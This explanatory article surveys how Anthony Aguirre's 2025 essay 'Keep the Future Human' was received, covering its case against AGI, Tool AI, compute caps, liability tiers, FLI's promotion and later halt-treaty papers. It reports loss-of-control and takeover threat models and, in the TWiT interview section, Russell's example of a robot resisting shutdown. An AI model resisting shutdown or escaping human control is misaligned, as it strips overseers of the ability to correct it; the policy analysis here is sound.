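# How "Keep the Future Human" was received by AI safety advocates and commentators

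## What the essay argued and how it was published

*Keep the Future Human* is a March 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He also heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit known for its 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models. In the essay, Aguirre asks governments to prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, which he calls "closing the gates". By AGI he means AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. He would still allow a large industry of what he calls Tool AI, meaning systems that serve human purposes under human control and lack a high level of at least one of AGI's three properties.

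The essay is the fourth version of a paper that Aguirre first posted in November 2023. Much of its reasoning was already in the previous version, *Close the Gates* (2024), and he kept some long passages almost word for word.

### From the race to replacement

Aguirre writes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to build AGI, and that Meta and Microsoft have since taken much the same path. He expects them to succeed. In the ten years to September 2024, the compute used in the largest training run (the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) grew a hundred-million-fold. He also listed fifteen human capabilities in which the models of that time were weak and guessed what each would take. For fourteen of them, he put the chance that AI would need new or poorly known techniques at 30 percent or less. The exception was sentience, at 85 percent, and he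 doubted that a very capable AI would need it.

Progress in AI also speeds up further progress, since AI already helps to write code, design chips and train other AI. Investors and rivals press companies to keep advancing, and Aguirre saw almost no regulation restraining them.

"Keep the Future Human" warns that AI will replace people. AI makes a person more able while that person sets the task and judges the result, but once AI can do every task, the person is no longer needed. Workers would lose their jobs, and then managers and generals would hand over their decisions too, because anyone who kept deciding at human speed would fall behind competitors who let AI decide.

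In the 2024 text, Aguirre gives four reasons to expect that people would lose control of such systems, ordered so that each still holds if someone solves the problem before it. First, nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what people want. Second, a truly benevolent AI would have to refuse harmful orders, so people would not fully control it. Third, if the AI obeyed instead, its owner would be like a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster, and would end up approving whatever the staff proposed. Fourth, if the owner somehow kept real control, rival governments would see a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy the system.

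Because of this ordering, no single technical advance would refute the argument. A critic who thinks alignment (getting AI to do what people want) is solvable has answered only the first step. But the later steps are forecasts about how managers and states behave, and Aguirre supports them mostly with analogies. He writes that loss of control might turn out well or very badly, and that "nobody really knows". In the 2025 essay he expects, with very high likelihood, some combination of social upheaval, war between great powers, loss of control and runaway superintelligence.

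### The triple intersection and Tool AI

Aguirre defines AGI as the "triple intersection", or overlap, of strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A law against AGI would need some such definition to distinguish it from the AI that people already use. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. It is strongly general if it can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

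A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert is high in autonomy and, at its one task, high in intelligence. It is low in generality because it cannot do other work, such as drafting a contract or running a taxi firm. Aguirre would leave such a car under the rules that cars already face. If the same system could also take on any office job at expert level, still without supervision, it would enter the triple intersection of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. It could then replace a taxi firm's dispatcher and managers as well as the driver. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, stays outside the intersection on his scoring because it is general but neither autonomous nor expert-level.

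The boundaries are less sharp than this suggests, as Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote. Greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with impaired planning ability, or building "oracles" that answer questions but avoid those about what to do. These suggestions are only sketches, but much depends on them because a highly intelligent, general and passive system is the kind of Tool AI that would be most useful.

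He argues that Tool AI is enough, pointing first to how much narrow systems have done with little compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. Medicine and physics already have experts, he argues, and good tools would let them work faster. For jobs that need both breadth and great skill, engineers could combine several components, none of them close to AGI, that exchange messages people can read. For systems that act on their own, he wants guarantees like those safety engineers give, with a probability of failure and a reason to believe the number. He hopes to provide them through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as an off-switch that works. This is currently feasible only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

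Aguirre grants that cures for disease would come later on this path, and calls the delay "a real cost". He replies that humanity can always build AGI later, once it is safe, and "almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards. The exceptions are people who die of something curable in the meantime, and whether the reply persuades depends largely on how much weight the reader gives them. He also warns that Tool AI could help someone make a chemical weapon, impersonate people at scale, displace workers and manipulate users one by one. His answer to whether society can manage these risks is "a clear...maybe".

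Little of this was new in 2025, and Aguirre credits his predecessors. Eric Drexler had proposed a modular approach called Comprehensive AI Services in 2019, and David Dalrymple and others had proposed an Open Agency Architecture. A later author who recommends tools over agents may well have gotten the idea from this earlier work, so similarity to the essay is weak evidence of its influence.

### The four measures

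The plan begins with compute oversight. A standards body would set rules for counting an AI model's compute, and developers would report every model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation. Reports could start as good-faith quarterly estimates and would later include cryptographic proof. The count would include data preparation and fine-tuning. To close a loophole, it would also include a large model's training compute when a developer trains a smaller model on its outputs.

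On top of the reports sit two compute caps, which governments could adjust:

- **10²⁷ FLOP** limits the total calculation that goes into a model and its outputs, with training as the main part. That is about fifty times the estimate Aguirre uses for GPT-4, and more than anyone had used to train a system when he wrote.
- **10²⁰ FLOP per second** limits how fast a system may calculate while it runs. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ with roughly a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, so this cap corresponds to about 100,000 of them.

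A cluster running flat out at the speed cap would use up the total allowance in a little under four months.

Enforcement would rely on advanced chips, which only a handful of companies make. Manufacturers can build in security features, such as one that stops a chip from working unless a "governor" keeps renewing its license. A chip could also reveal roughly where it is, because the speed of light limits how quickly a distant chip can answer a signed message. In Aguirre's example, the United States first asks companies to stop any training run above the cap. Within about a year, it requires registration and the new hardware controls. It then negotiates a treaty with China and the other chipmaking countries, under an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

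The third measure is liability, which Aguirre likes because legislators can act on it before regulators have written detailed standards. Developers of systems in the triple intersection would face strict liability, so they would be liable for harm even if no one proved fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies responsible for a system would be liable and would have to divide the damages among themselves. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could qualify for ordinary liability instead by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it uses little compute. Judges could also order a dangerous project to halt.

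"Keep the Future Human" lastly proposes safety and security standards in five tiers. A system weak in all three properties faces no requirements. A system strong in one may need a safety case before release, depending on its risk and use, while a system strong in two needs registration, a safety case and independent audits. For a system strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training starts, and the developer must later guarantee a bounded risk of major harm and include a kill switch that nobody can remove. Any system above either compute cap falls into the top tier, and training or deploying it is illegal until governments agree to lift the cap.

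So the essay's provisions would allow AGI under a strict conditional license and ban outright only systems above the compute caps. Aguirre says that a compute cap is too blunt to prevent AGI unless it is set quite low, and he relies on liability to make companies wait until they can build AGI that is trustworthy and controllable. Readers who praise or attack the essay as a call for an outright ban on AGI are responding to its rhetoric, which is stronger than its provisions.

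Aguirre himself raised a serious objection to the compute caps before others criticized them. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems followed that trend, governments would have to cut the cap tenfold about every two and a half years just to keep capability from rising. He concedes that a compute limit would not be useful for very long in that case.

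### Four versions under three titles

Aguirre posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in November 2023 as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* and revised it in January 2024. The September 2024 version shortened the title to *Close the Gates* and withdrew an earlier version's claim that no model could by itself reason carefully and reliably through many formal steps. Aguirre now noted that OpenAI's o1-preview had shown a strong ability to do so.

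The March 2025 rewrite is 62 pages long and redefines the kind of AI it argues against. In 2024 Aguirre had mostly avoided the term AGI and written of "superhuman general-purpose AI", a category based on how capable a general system is. In the rewrite he made autonomy part of the definition, and with that change he introduced the triple intersection, the liability regime and the tiers. The 2024 plan had relied on compute limits, which he called a "first and foundational step". He also changed the example figures and added a long account of what to build instead, including a government program for secure and controllable AI modeled on the Apollo program.

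| | September 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs that developers must register | above 10²⁵ FLOP | above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cap on training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Cluster speed that triggers hardware checks | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Cap on running speed | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

The most striking change is to the speed cap, which is ten thousand times higher in the 2025 plan than it was in 2024. Aguirre had estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to handle text at human speed, so the 2024 cap would have held such a model to about the pace of a person. Part of the increase arises because the old cap applied to a single neural network, while the new one covers a whole system of connected networks. Even so, the 2025 plan drops the idea of keeping powerful AI near human speed.

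All this makes the essay's readers hard to count. SSRN, another preprint server, shows 1,354 downloads and 5,735 abstract views, but Aguirre's page there dates from 17 November 2023 and was last revised on 6 March 2025, so some of the downloads are probably of the older texts. A citation dated 2023 may likewise refer to a paper that doesn't include the triple intersection. Other readers will have used the essay's own website, *Keep The Future Human*, which has an executive summary and a guide to the chapters, and gives a full reading time of two to three hours.

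### The author's disclaimer and the manuscript's readers

In the acknowledgments, Aguirre states that the essay gives his own opinions and is not an official position of FLI. The 2024 version had the same disclaimer. In 2025 he added that his views and the institute's are "compatible", and he pointed readers elsewhere for FLI's official position. The essay is only partly separate from FLI, because he runs the institute, it published and promoted the essay, and the website gives an FLI email address for corrections.

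He also thanks the people who commented on the manuscript, including Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who founded FLI with Aguirre and others, and several FLI staff members, among them Mark Brakel, Emilia Javorsky and Hamza Chaudhry. Commenting on a draft does not imply agreement with its conclusions, and some of these readers may have argued with it at length. But later praise from any of them is not evidence that the essay persuaded someone new to it. The same caution applies to the endorsements that FLI later published.

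People outside FLI were also involved, however. In 2024 Aguirre thanked Dalrymple for thoughts on compute limits, and he cites Dalrymple's modular design in support of Tool AI. If Dalrymple defended the caps, he would be defending a proposal he had helped to shape.

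## Who endorsed the essay and how it was promoted

### The three endorsements

Aguirre and FLI quote praise from Stuart Russell, Brad Carson and Jaron Lanier on the essay's homepage. None of the three is among the people Aguirre thanks in the *Acknowledgements* for commenting on the manuscript. But organizations choose the quotations on their own homepages, so these show that the essay had some prominent admirers, but not how many readers disagreed with it.

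Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He reduces the essay to three points: creating AGI is "suicidal", people are doing it because they expect enormous benefits, and they can get those benefits without it. These points cover the case against AGI and the case for Tool AI but leave out the four measures, so his endorsement doesn't show whether he thinks a compute cap or strict liability would work. He is also more certain than Aguirre, who leaves open how a loss of control would turn out and grants that some benefits would be delayed.

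Carson, a former congressman, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group. He calls the essay "a compelling and vital path forward" and praises it for encouraging innovation and scientific progress while protecting national security and public safety. He doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, so he leaves out Aguirre's central demand. Someone who read only Carson's words could take the essay for a general plea for sensible regulation. He also doesn't say whether Congress would pass the four measures, though his experience there would have made his opinion useful.

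Lanier, a computer scientist and author who helped pioneer virtual reality, calls the essay "the most actionable approach to AI". He is the only one of the three to praise the plan as practical, and he comes closest to backing the homepage's claim that all four measures are politically feasible and possible with today's technology. But his endorsement is two short sentences, and he doesn't name a measure or a danger or give a reason for his opinion.

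Russell's ties to FLI go back a decade. In 2015 FLI awarded about $7 million in research grants from a donation by Elon Musk. Futurism listed Russell's project on how AI systems can learn from observation among the winners. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) lists Aguirre as a contact for the program, which was to fund each team for up to three years. FLI also helped fund Russell's center, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), although the largest grant that article reports, $5.5 million, came from the Open Philanthropy Project. In March 2022, Wikipedia's article *Future of Life Institute* listed Russell on FLI's Scientific Advisory Board.

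These ties mean that FLI was quoting a longtime ally, though they don't make Russell's praise insincere. He has long held the view he expresses, and on his FLI profile page, *Stuart Russell*, he describes the problem of keeping power forever over entities "far more powerful than ourselves". His endorsement is good evidence that a leading AI researcher agrees with the essay's main claim, but weak evidence that the essay changed anyone's mind.

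### FLI's launch campaign

Aguirre dated the essay 5 March 2025, and FLI released a promotional video the next day. The video's title, *We Can't Stop AI – Here's What To Do Instead* (2025), fits Aguirre's distinction between AGI, which he wants to stop, and the AI that he would allow.

The website offers an interactive summary for people who wouldn't read the full text, and Aguirre says the executive summary takes ten minutes to read.

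On 13 March FLI devoted an episode of its podcast, *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), to the essay. The conversation lasts more than 70 minutes, about 20 of them on how governments could coordinate a slowdown and monitor training runs. The host also raised objections, including that reasoning models might undermine limits on compute. FLI then featured the essay, the summary and the videos in its newsletter *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan* (2025), which had more than 44,000 subscribers.

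The campaign also included a talk by Aguirre on 9 March at an Axios event that FLI sponsored in Austin, Texas, during the South by Southwest festival. He argued that people can either use AI tools to extend their abilities or build AGI that "makes us replaceable". Axios (2025) put his remarks at the end of its report on the event, *"AI is here to stay" and it can make lives better*, under the label "Content from sponsored segment", and didn't name the essay.

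Axios journalists interviewed the other speakers: Senator Mike Rounds, Sarah Bird of Microsoft and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. None of them responded to Aguirre's proposal in the remarks Axios reported. Toner expected very radical change spread over five to fifteen years, which she thought would leave time to do a lot about it. Axios concluded that discussing extreme outcomes can overwhelm people and leave them feeling they have no control. Aguirre's talk therefore belongs with FLI's advertising, even though it appeared on a news site.

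### The creative contest

FLI's largest effort came six months later, on 3 September 2025, when it launched a contest for creative works based on the essay. It had already run a similar contest about superintelligence. According to FLI's *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* (2025), people could enter any digital work that took no more than 20 minutes to enjoy, and suggested formats included video essays, comics, games and a plank for a political party's platform. Submissions were open from 1 to 30 November. Entrants could be of any age and live anywhere, and they could use AI if they disclosed how much.

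FLI offered five grand prizes of $10,000, ten runner-up prizes of $5,000 and up to five special prizes of $2,500, for a total of $112,500 if it gave out all of them. Winners with a strong plan for reaching an audience could receive another $500 or more to carry it out. FLI also promised a $30 Amazon voucher to anyone who referred someone who then made a sincere submission to the contest.

Aguirre and his colleagues at FLI judged the contest. Their first criterion was whether an entry showed an understanding of the essay and served the contest's goals, which included spreading the essay's ideas and motivating people to act on them. They also scored craft and ease of access. Someone who understood the essay but disagreed with it would therefore have had little reason to enter.

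FLI's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), its newsletter of 31 December, reported more than 300 submissions and over $100,000 in awards. There were five grand prize winners, ten runners-up and nine special prize winners, so FLI gave four more special prizes than it had planned. The grand prizes went to:

- *The AI After Tomorrow*, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, a board game in which two players cooperate to contain an AGI. They have to find four "Solutions" before six "Consequences" occur.
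- *The Alignment Game*, by Radina Kraeva, a simulation that puts the player in charge of AI policy. Seven decisions, on matters such as compute limits and liability, lead to one of six futures.
- *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, by Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder, a 3D animation that explains the race to AGI and the essay's four measures.
- *The Choice Before Us*, by Nick Shapiro, a game about running an AI startup whose systems drift toward AGI as their autonomy, generality and intelligence rise.
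- *The Button*, by Vaibhav Jain, a short story about an alignment researcher at a leading AI laboratory who is terrified that her side will win the race.

Several of these works draw on the essay's details as well as its mood. Shapiro built a game around the triple intersection, and Kraeva turned the policy proposals into choices. The four Solutions in Malfa and Tognozzi's game probably stand for the four measures. But *The Button*, at least as FLI describes it, could have been based on almost any warning about an AI race.

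A special prize went to *Popping the AI barrier*, a series of four Instagram posts with titles inspired by pop songs. Its creator cites the essay as the source and wants to reach young people, especially women, who care about technology but rarely read long essays. FLI hoped the contest would put the argument into a form for people who would never have read the original, and this series did. FLI didn't report how many people saw the winning works, so the total of 300 measures output rather than audience size.

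Some entrants departed widely from Aguirre's proposals. In Adekoya's *When the Machines Remembered Us* (2025), an economist in Lagos in 2050 looks back on how humanity survived. This closely follows one of FLI's suggested premises, in which someone in 2050 reflects on how people achieved a flourishing future. But in Adekoya's synopsis, the world moves from near-chaos to cooperation as AI systems begin to show compassion. That is closer to the hope for a benevolent AI, which Aguirre distrusts, than to his case for AI tools.

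The contest entries count as uptake, since their makers used the essay and many credited it. But FLI had asked for them and offered money, and entrants knew that the essay's author would be judging. The number of submissions also doesn't show how many people read the essay, because one person could enter several times and a team could enter together. FLI disqualified anything that appeared online early and told winners to publish in the 48 hours before it announced the results, so a burst of works about the essay in mid-December would have reflected the contest rules rather than spontaneous interest.

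FLI also advertised the contest on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. People often debate AI risk there. The post listed the prizes, judging criteria and referral vouchers, and asked members to register and spread the word. In December 2025 it had a net score of 25 points from members' votes and no comments.

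That score shows that some members saw the announcement and that approval outweighed disapproval, but not what they thought of the essay. FLI's post advertised a contest and didn't argue for closing the gates, so a member who rejected compute caps could still have voted for it as a useful opportunity for artists. The lack of comments is just as hard to interpret, because a list of prizes and deadlines gives people little to argue with. The movement's opportunities board also listed the contest, under AI safety and policy, with an AI-written description. That listing helped people find the contest but isn't evidence of what anyone thought of Aguirre's plan.

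### Outside interviews and press coverage

Independent hosts questioned the essay more closely. On 19 March 2025, Aguirre appeared on *Intelligent Machines*, a technology podcast from the network TWiT. The discussion centered on the essay, according to TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI* (2025), a summary written by an AI and edited by a person. Aguirre said the chance that developers would achieve autonomous general intelligence was "nearly 100%" on current research trends. Paris Martineau, one of the hosts, challenged his confidence that companies could build superintelligent systems, and he pointed to the enormous investment and to steady improvement on every measure. Leo Laporte, another host, asked why such a system would threaten people at all. Aguirre answered with Russell's example of a robot that resists being switched off because it could then no longer fetch the coffee.

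Laporte also compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Aguirre replied that no such enemy exists today and that people "could easily not build these things". The summary covers the danger at length but mentions none of the four measures. The interview was also only one item in a show of almost four hours, according to the episode listing for *Flippin' the Bird* (2025).

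The policy proposals got more attention on 31 July, when the podcaster Spencer Greenberg interviewed Aguirre for Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025). When Greenberg asked what kind of regulation would be right, Aguirre brought up the essay himself. He said safety standards should be the main safeguard, liability should apply to companies that fail to meet them, and a compute cap should serve as a "backstop" against superintelligence. He liked the cap, though it is blunt, because inspectors can measure it and governments can write it into a treaty without arguing over wording.

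Greenberg then asked how much American restrictions would help if China didn't adopt them. Aguirre answered that both governments would have to conclude, for their own selfish reasons, that they couldn't control such systems, and he called making that case his "job one". So he accepts that the plan depends on persuading two rival governments of a disputed technical claim. They also discussed entropy, prediction markets and whether we live in a simulation, so much of the episode is about Aguirre rather than the essay.

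The fullest written summary from outside FLI was *AGI is coming*, a newsletter that Project Liberty published on 25 March 2025. Project Liberty campaigns for people to have more control over digital technology. It listed the essay's risks, described Tool AI and gave all four measures. It also presented the optimists' case, including the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Project Liberty warned that a country that regulates itself may fall behind others, and it called the choice between progress and safety a false one.

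Project Liberty gave the essay a fair but not fully independent hearing. It disclosed that FLI belongs to its alliance of partner organizations, and it described the proposed measures in almost the same words as the essay's homepage, without examining whether any of them would work. To show that the public agrees with Aguirre, it cited a 2023 survey in which 82 percent of Americans wanted AI development to go "slowly and deliberately". That is much milder than supporting a legal ban on systems above a compute cap, and the pollsters asked the question well before the essay came out.

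Aguirre also discussed Tool AI and what he calls "Replacement AI" on the Existential Hope Podcast, in an interview that doubled as a guest lecture for an online course. The episode description includes the phrase "keep the future human" but doesn't clearly refer to the essay. The interview helped spread Aguirre's ideas, but the Existential Hope project is run by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports new technologies and had received an award listed in FLI's *2022 Grants*.

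FLI's other projects drew far more attention from major news organizations than these interviews brought to the essay. The *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and a Politico newsletter covered FLI's recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan the month the essay came out. In December, Reuters, Forbes, the *Los Angeles Times* and others reported on FLI's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices.

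## How researchers and forum writers responded to the argument

### Two papers on halting AI

Researchers outside FLI took up the essay in July 2025, when Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) published *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper on the technology governments would need to stop dangerous AI work. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, and the Keep The Future Human website doesn't list any of them among the people thanked for comments on the manuscript. Their paper is therefore evidence that people outside Aguirre's circle took up the essay. But they already wanted governments to be able to halt AI development, so it doesn't show that the essay changed their minds.

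The paper compares five plans: two of its own, Aguirre's essay, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and others, and *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. It includes the last three partly because few other plans for a halt had enough detail to assess, which is the closest it comes to praising Aguirre's essay. Its two-sentence description of the essay covers the hardware-enforced compute limits and the extra liability for systems in the triple intersection. The paper leaves out Tool AI and doesn't argue for or against Aguirre's reasons for closing the gates.

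They also don't say whether Aguirre's plan is better than *Superintelligence Strategy*, which came out in the same month. Hendrycks and his coauthors want states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that could produce destabilizing AI, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They add export controls and tight security to keep the technology from rogue actors. Aguirre also expects rivals to sabotage each other's training runs and chip factories, but he sees this as a danger. He thinks the attacks would stop only once all parties had lost the ability to race or the ability to attack, which probably means a catastrophic war. He says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, which would put all of the most advanced development under a single international body, though he thinks it needs even more political will than his own plan.

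Barnett and colleagues then list 35 technical interventions and grade how ready each is. They conclude that all five plans require substantial control over compute, through chip tracking, monitoring of data centers or restrictions on manufacturing. That supports Aguirre's choice to begin with compute oversight and caps. Most of the plans also need secure model weights and limits on open release. Aguirre also wants strong restrictions on public releases, because users can strip out the safeguards. The list doesn't include liability because it covers only technical measures.

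Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of his controls, and that manufacturers could add many of the requirements through software and firmware updates. But Barnett and colleagues give chips that verify their own location or enforce limits on their own use their lowest grade, which means that not even a working prototype exists. The two positions are partly compatible, since Aguirre says that robust controls would have to wait for later generations of chips. Barnett and colleagues also give their top grade to tracking shipments, inspecting data centers and setting compute thresholds, so governments could begin enforcing a cap with inspectors and records. However, Aguirre relies on self-enforcing chips to keep his promise that the plan would avoid intrusive surveillance, and if those chips aren't ready, inspectors would have to do much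 of the enforcement.

In November 2025 the same three researchers and a fourth colleague, Brian Abeyta, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, the two countries also at the center of Aguirre's plan. When they introduce the agreement, they don't name Aguirre or his essay, but they cite three earlier proposals for preventing superintelligence by number, and the essay may be one of them. The three researchers certainly knew the essay, but they didn't necessarily base the treaty on it, and the treaty's limits are far stricter than Aguirre's.

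| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training that needs a report or approval | above 10²⁵ FLOP | above 10²² FLOP |
| Prohibited training | above 10²⁷ FLOP | above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Cluster that triggers extra controls | about 1,000 H100 chips | more than 16 H100 chips |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows how far apart the two plans are. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their treaty would make it illegal to train a new model on that scale, whereas the same amount of compute would fall below the reporting threshold in Aguirre's plan.

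They set the limit so low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same compute. Aguirre's four measures include no such restriction. He would lower the cap as algorithms improve, which leaves researchers free to publish but means governments have to keep catching up with them.

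Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In Aguirre's example, the United States pauses first, then allows about a year for registration and hardware controls. He would open talks with other governments at the start and warn them that the pause might end if they refused to join. Those talks might have to succeed much faster than his schedule suggests. But his pause would cover only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold no company had reached when he wrote, so American companies would have lost little at first.

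### LessWrong and the EA Forum

A web search for the essay's title and "LessWrong" turns up no thread about it on that site, where many AI safety researchers publish and criticize ideas. There may still be comments inside other threads, or a discussion of the 2023 version under its older title. On the EA Forum, the one known post is FLI's contest announcement, which drew no comments.

These readers may have been silent because the essay offered them little that was new, since they had been debating tool-like AI and compute limits for years. It is equally possible that few of them read it. LessWrong's general arguments about pausing AI are not about Aguirre's plan, but some are relevant to whether it would work, as are objections that other people have raised without mentioning him.

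### Whether tools would remain tools

Well before Aguirre wrote the essay, critics of tool-like AI argued that tools tend to become agents. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it. An agent is faster and more useful because it acts at once, so customers will pay more for it, and developers have a strong incentive to turn the tool into an agent.

This is a general objection, not a reply to Aguirre, but his own account of the AI race supports it. He notes that AI companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". He also expects competition to make generals and executives hand over their decisions, and competition that strong would presumably make software companies give up Tool AI too.

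Aguirre relies mainly on the law to keep tools passive, and doesn't expect the market to do it. To qualify as passive and escape strict liability, a system must be very limited in its ability to carry out complex tasks without direct human control "even under modest modification". Suppose a company sells an expert-level model that only answers questions, but a customer can turn it into an agent by adding a short program that feeds its answers back to it and carries them out. That model wouldn't qualify as passive. The company's executives could be liable for gross negligence, so they would have a personal reason to build something harder to convert.

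Aguirre also allows some agents, including self-driving cars and personal assistants that are weaker than human experts. The objection therefore matters most for systems that are both general and expert, which are also the most valuable. If a short program is enough to make most of these systems autonomous, few of them will qualify as passive under the wording that closes the loophole, and Tool AI will be a smaller category than his promises about its benefits suggest.

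His answer is to build capable systems out of several limited parts. He admits that this may take more engineering than training one enormous network, but argues that compute caps would make the modular design the more practical choice. The caps would have to be low enough to make the enormous network impractical.

Aguirre repeated this position in a later episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast about his essay series *A Better Path for AI*, arguing for purpose-built tools under human control, with liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the model. He and his critics agree that companies left to themselves will build agents, but they disagree about whether governments can stop them. The essay gives no example of a law that has held back such a profitable form of software.

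### What people would give up

Another common objection is that a world without AGI would lose enormous benefits. It appears, for example, in Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety. This is a general case for building AGI, and DeepMind has an obvious interest in it because the company's purpose is to build AGI.

Researchers who sympathize with Aguirre accept part of the objection. Barnett and colleagues, who discuss his plan, write that restricting AI would "necessarily slow the realization of some technological benefits", but they believe many advantages of narrow AI would remain available. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial capabilities among the drawbacks of their treaty, and they expect the halt to last for decades if necessary.

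Aguirre replies that people "may lose surprisingly little". He argues that society has barely begun to use the AI it already has, and quotes the economist Michael Webb, a former DeepMind researcher, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could drive 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained anything larger. The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP allows about fifty times GPT-4's training compute, far more than Webb assumed. Aguirre suggests that a developer could use half of a compute budget for general training and the other half to make the model superhuman at a narrower range of tasks.

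Aguirre also disputes that AGI would be good for most people's incomes. He cites modeling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which automation raises productivity and wages up to a point, after which productivity keeps growing but wages collapse because AI replaces workers altogether. He concludes that closing the gates would preserve the productivity without the collapse in wages. In the model, however, it would preserve only the productivity gained up to that point and give up any later gains. A government that could tax and share out those later gains might prefer to have them, so this part of his reply also depends on his doubt that anyone could govern a world with AGI.

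Webb's estimate has a similar limit. It suggests that a pause wouldn't cause economic stagnation, but it doesn't show that Tool AI would cure diseases as quickly as AGI. Aguirre answers that AGI can wait because a disaster caused by rushing might be permanent. He adds that new medicines would do little good if unstable AI caused a global war.

The strength of that argument depends on how likely the disaster is, how much waiting would reduce the chance of it and how long the wait would be. Aguirre gives no figure for the wait. Most people would gladly accept a five-year delay to avoid a 10 percent chance of extinction. A fifty-year delay is harder to judge, because most of the adults who agreed to it would die before it ended, and some researchers might still call AGI unsafe then. He is right that a disaster could be irreversible, but his reply is weaker against someone who thinks that safe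 AGI is close, or that waiting would do little to make it safer.

### The training cap and the models of 2026

Events since the essay came out have most strengthened the objection that compute caps become less effective over time. As developers find better algorithms, they need less compute for the same result. Models can also become more capable without a larger training run by reasoning for longer when they answer a question.

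The second point came up on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in March 2025, and the essay's accounting rules address it. Because the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP covers a model's outputs as well as its training, a developer couldn't escape the rules by moving compute from training to reasoning. But the cap is high enough to allow almost any amount of reasoning that a company would want to sell. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could spend another 9 × 10²⁶ on one answer, which would take about 104 days at the highest speed Aguirre would permit.

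Better algorithms are the harder problem, and Anthropic published important evidence on them in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of those models set performance records. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, not to Aguirre.

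Aguirre's cap is ten times that figure, so it would have stopped none of those models. Lowering it at the rate he discusses wouldn't have stopped them either. If governments had adopted the cap in March 2025 and cut it by a factor of 2.5 a year, to match the image-recognition trend he cites, it would have fallen about fivefold by December 2026, to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is still twice the level that most of the year's Claude models stayed under. Even the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in the essay's 2024 version would have allowed them.

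The liability measure also has a compute exemption, which weakens one reply Aguirre could make, that he meant the cap mainly for superintelligence and left AGI to liability and the tiers. A developer can avoid strict liability by keeping a system below a threshold "at least 10x lower" than the caps, and needs only credible estimates of the compute. If legislators set that threshold as high as the essay permits, it would be 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for operation. Most of the 2026 Claude models would meet the training half of the test, however autonomous, general and intelligent they were. As written, the exemption could therefore cover the kind of system that strict liability is meant to deter. Legislators could prevent this by setting a much lower threshold, and a system strong in all three properties would still need approval under the top tiers.

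Anthropic's figure doesn't exactly match Aguirre's because he counts compute more broadly. Some Claude models might exceed 10²⁶ FLOP if the total included compute used for any larger models whose outputs helped train them.

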